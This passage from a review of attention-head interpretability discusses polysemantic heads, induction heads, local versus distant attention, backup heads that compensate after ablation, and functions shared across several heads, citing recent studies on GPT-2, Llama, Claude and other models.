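The estimate that 90% of heads have several jobs could be too high or too low. A head whose ten inspected features are related could still do something else, so Kissane and colleagues don't treat the 14 heads as proven to have only one job. A person reading the features could also miss a very general theme and wrongly count a head as having several jobs. Claude's answer-selection head would probably have looked polysemantic in this survey, because different kinds of text activate different features in it. MAPS gave much lower figures, but it covered only 20 relations.

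A label can also be too broad. L5H1 and L5H5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Kissane and colleagues found that L5H1 does this mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. On artificial sequences, L5H1's attention to the right token was below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5's attention was already 0.7 with one matching token.

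The difference also held on text from the training data. In passages changed so that only one token matched, L5H1's average attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still averaged 0.43. Two heads with the same label can therefore behave differently on the same sentence.

Other work supports the idea that many heads have several uses. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also help with acronyms, copying and comparing numbers. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a few heads that helped with different languages, grammatical problems and relations between words. It suggests that such heads may produce output that several tasks can use, so a head that helps with several tasks may be doing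 only one job.

### Heads that switch between near and distant text

Some heads look diffuse on average because they behave differently from one token to the next. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, studied this in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each token, they called a head local if

$$\sum_{i \in \text{near}} a_i \ge 0.6$$

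where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$, and "near" means the most recent 112 tokens plus the first 16, which act as sinks. In Llama 3 8B, some heads were local more than 95% of the time and others less than half the time. The rest switched between near and distant text depending on the token.

Donhauser and colleagues then stopped local heads from reading distant text. They could restrict up to 60% of heads without lowering the model's scores on long documents when they used the same set of heads for every token, and up to 90% when they chose the set again at each token. Many heads therefore need distant text only occasionally, and an average over all tokens doesn't show when they need it.

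How far back heads attend also depends on the question. When a long document came before a request to describe language models in a few sentences, which the model could answer without the document, almost every head outside the first layer became local. In principle, a model could drop an old topic by switching heads to nearby text when the user changes the subject. But this experiment separated text only by distance, so it doesn't show that any head responds to a change of topic.

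### When other heads take over

A head with one clear job can look unimportant when a researcher removes it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

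A backup head is hard to find because removing it from the intact model may do almost nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much a head's effect grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{main heads removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{main heads present})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is how much the model's predictions change when head $u$ is removed. In an invented example, a backup head's effect might grow from 0.02 to 0.40, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0.02. The effect of a head that always contributes might stay at 0.30, so its growth is also zero.

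This score ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is doing. When they removed the main heads and held the highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply, which shows that the highest-scoring heads do much of the repair.

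Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair involves no change of role. In their account, some components already push against the main signal in the intact model. When the signal disappears, so does the opposition, and it looks as if something has stepped in to help. They vary the strength of the signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and model a component's contribution as a straight line:

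$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. The component contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 when the signal is absent. An ablation would show 0.5 of repair, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases.

In four chat models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths quite well. But most of these components were neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected them because their weights involved words for truth or falsity. The evidence for heads is thinner. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

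Both kinds of repair may occur together. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and the model's other heads and MLP layers for 0.51. The 0.51 doesn't settle the dispute, because some of those other components could also have been opposing the answer before the removal.

So a small effect after an ablation is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter for negation. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they changed the attention of selected heads in Claude. Once they stopped the other heads from adjusting their attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

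### One function across many heads

A function can also be divided among heads from the start. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a clear case in a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Head L1H1 looks like a typical "previous token head", but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to that token.

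Bushnaq and colleagues split the layer's query and key weights into simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the residual stream. A piece can extend across all the heads in a layer. Ignoring the distance between tokens, a head's attention score is then

$$\mathrm{score}_h(i,j) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,(u_{h,c} \cdot u_{h,c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $c$ is a query piece and $c'$ is a key piece. The directions they respond to, $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$, are the same for every head. Only the middle factor depends on the head, so one pair of pieces can guide attention in several heads at once, more strongly in some than in others.

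One pair of query and key pieces was active on almost every token and directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The same query piece, paired with a different key piece, also helped most heads attend to punctuation and line breaks. Functions therefore didn't map one-to-one onto heads, since several heads shared one function and L1H1 took part in at least two.

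It is unclear how common this is in large models. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, about a quarter of the learned attention units were spread over several heads. However, Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real large model where a behavior is hard to see in any one head but clear in several together. The case in the small model doesn't quite meet that standard, because a researcher could recognize much of the behavior from L1H1 alone.

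Negation could easily be spread out in this way. That would fit the results in Gemma 3 12B, where resetting five heads together had a much larger effect than resetting what L31H13 alone read from words like "Spain".

### What a partial label can still do

A label that describes only part of what a head does is still useful if it correctly predicts what the head will do, or what will happen when someone changes the head. McDougall and colleagues showed that copy suppression accounts for most of the direct effect of L10H7 in GPT-2 small on ordinary text. The label "same-set suppression" covers much less of what the third Claude head does, but it correctly predicted that replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" would sharply reduce the head's attention to "a".

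Partial labels can also help to control a model. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One group of heads attended to "banana" when the color matched, and another did so when it didn't. Scaling the output of a single head from either group reversed the answer. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, so their labels also applied to arithmetic.

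Some labels assigned to heads using artificial prompts also hold on ordinary text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identified four induction heads in the open model OLMoE using synthetic sequences, then removed them while the model processed web text. Removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, measured at points where copying an earlier pattern gave the right word.

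In the Mistral census, Oskin used half of the novels to select 16 heads that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word, then turned their attention into a rule for predicting Mistral's next word in the other half. The rule raised agreement with Mistral by about 1.6 percentage points over a simple forecaster based on word patterns, compared with just under 1 point for the best rule that chose the earlier occurrence from the text alone. The gain is modest, but it shows that the "copy head" label helps predict Mistral's next word in text that wasn't used to choose the heads.

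*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) took this idea further by writing short programs that imitate the attention of individual heads. These programs could replace up to 30 to 40% of a model's heads without significantly lowering its scores on reasoning tasks. Replacement worked best when it began with the heads that the programs imitated most closely, and the result is less impressive if many of the replaced heads hardly matter for the tasks. Still, a fairly simple description seems enough for many heads.

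The main risk of a label that covers only part of what a head does is side effects. Someone who switched off the line-width head to change where Claude breaks lines could also disturb how it reads years and long words, and couldn't have predicted this from the head's name.
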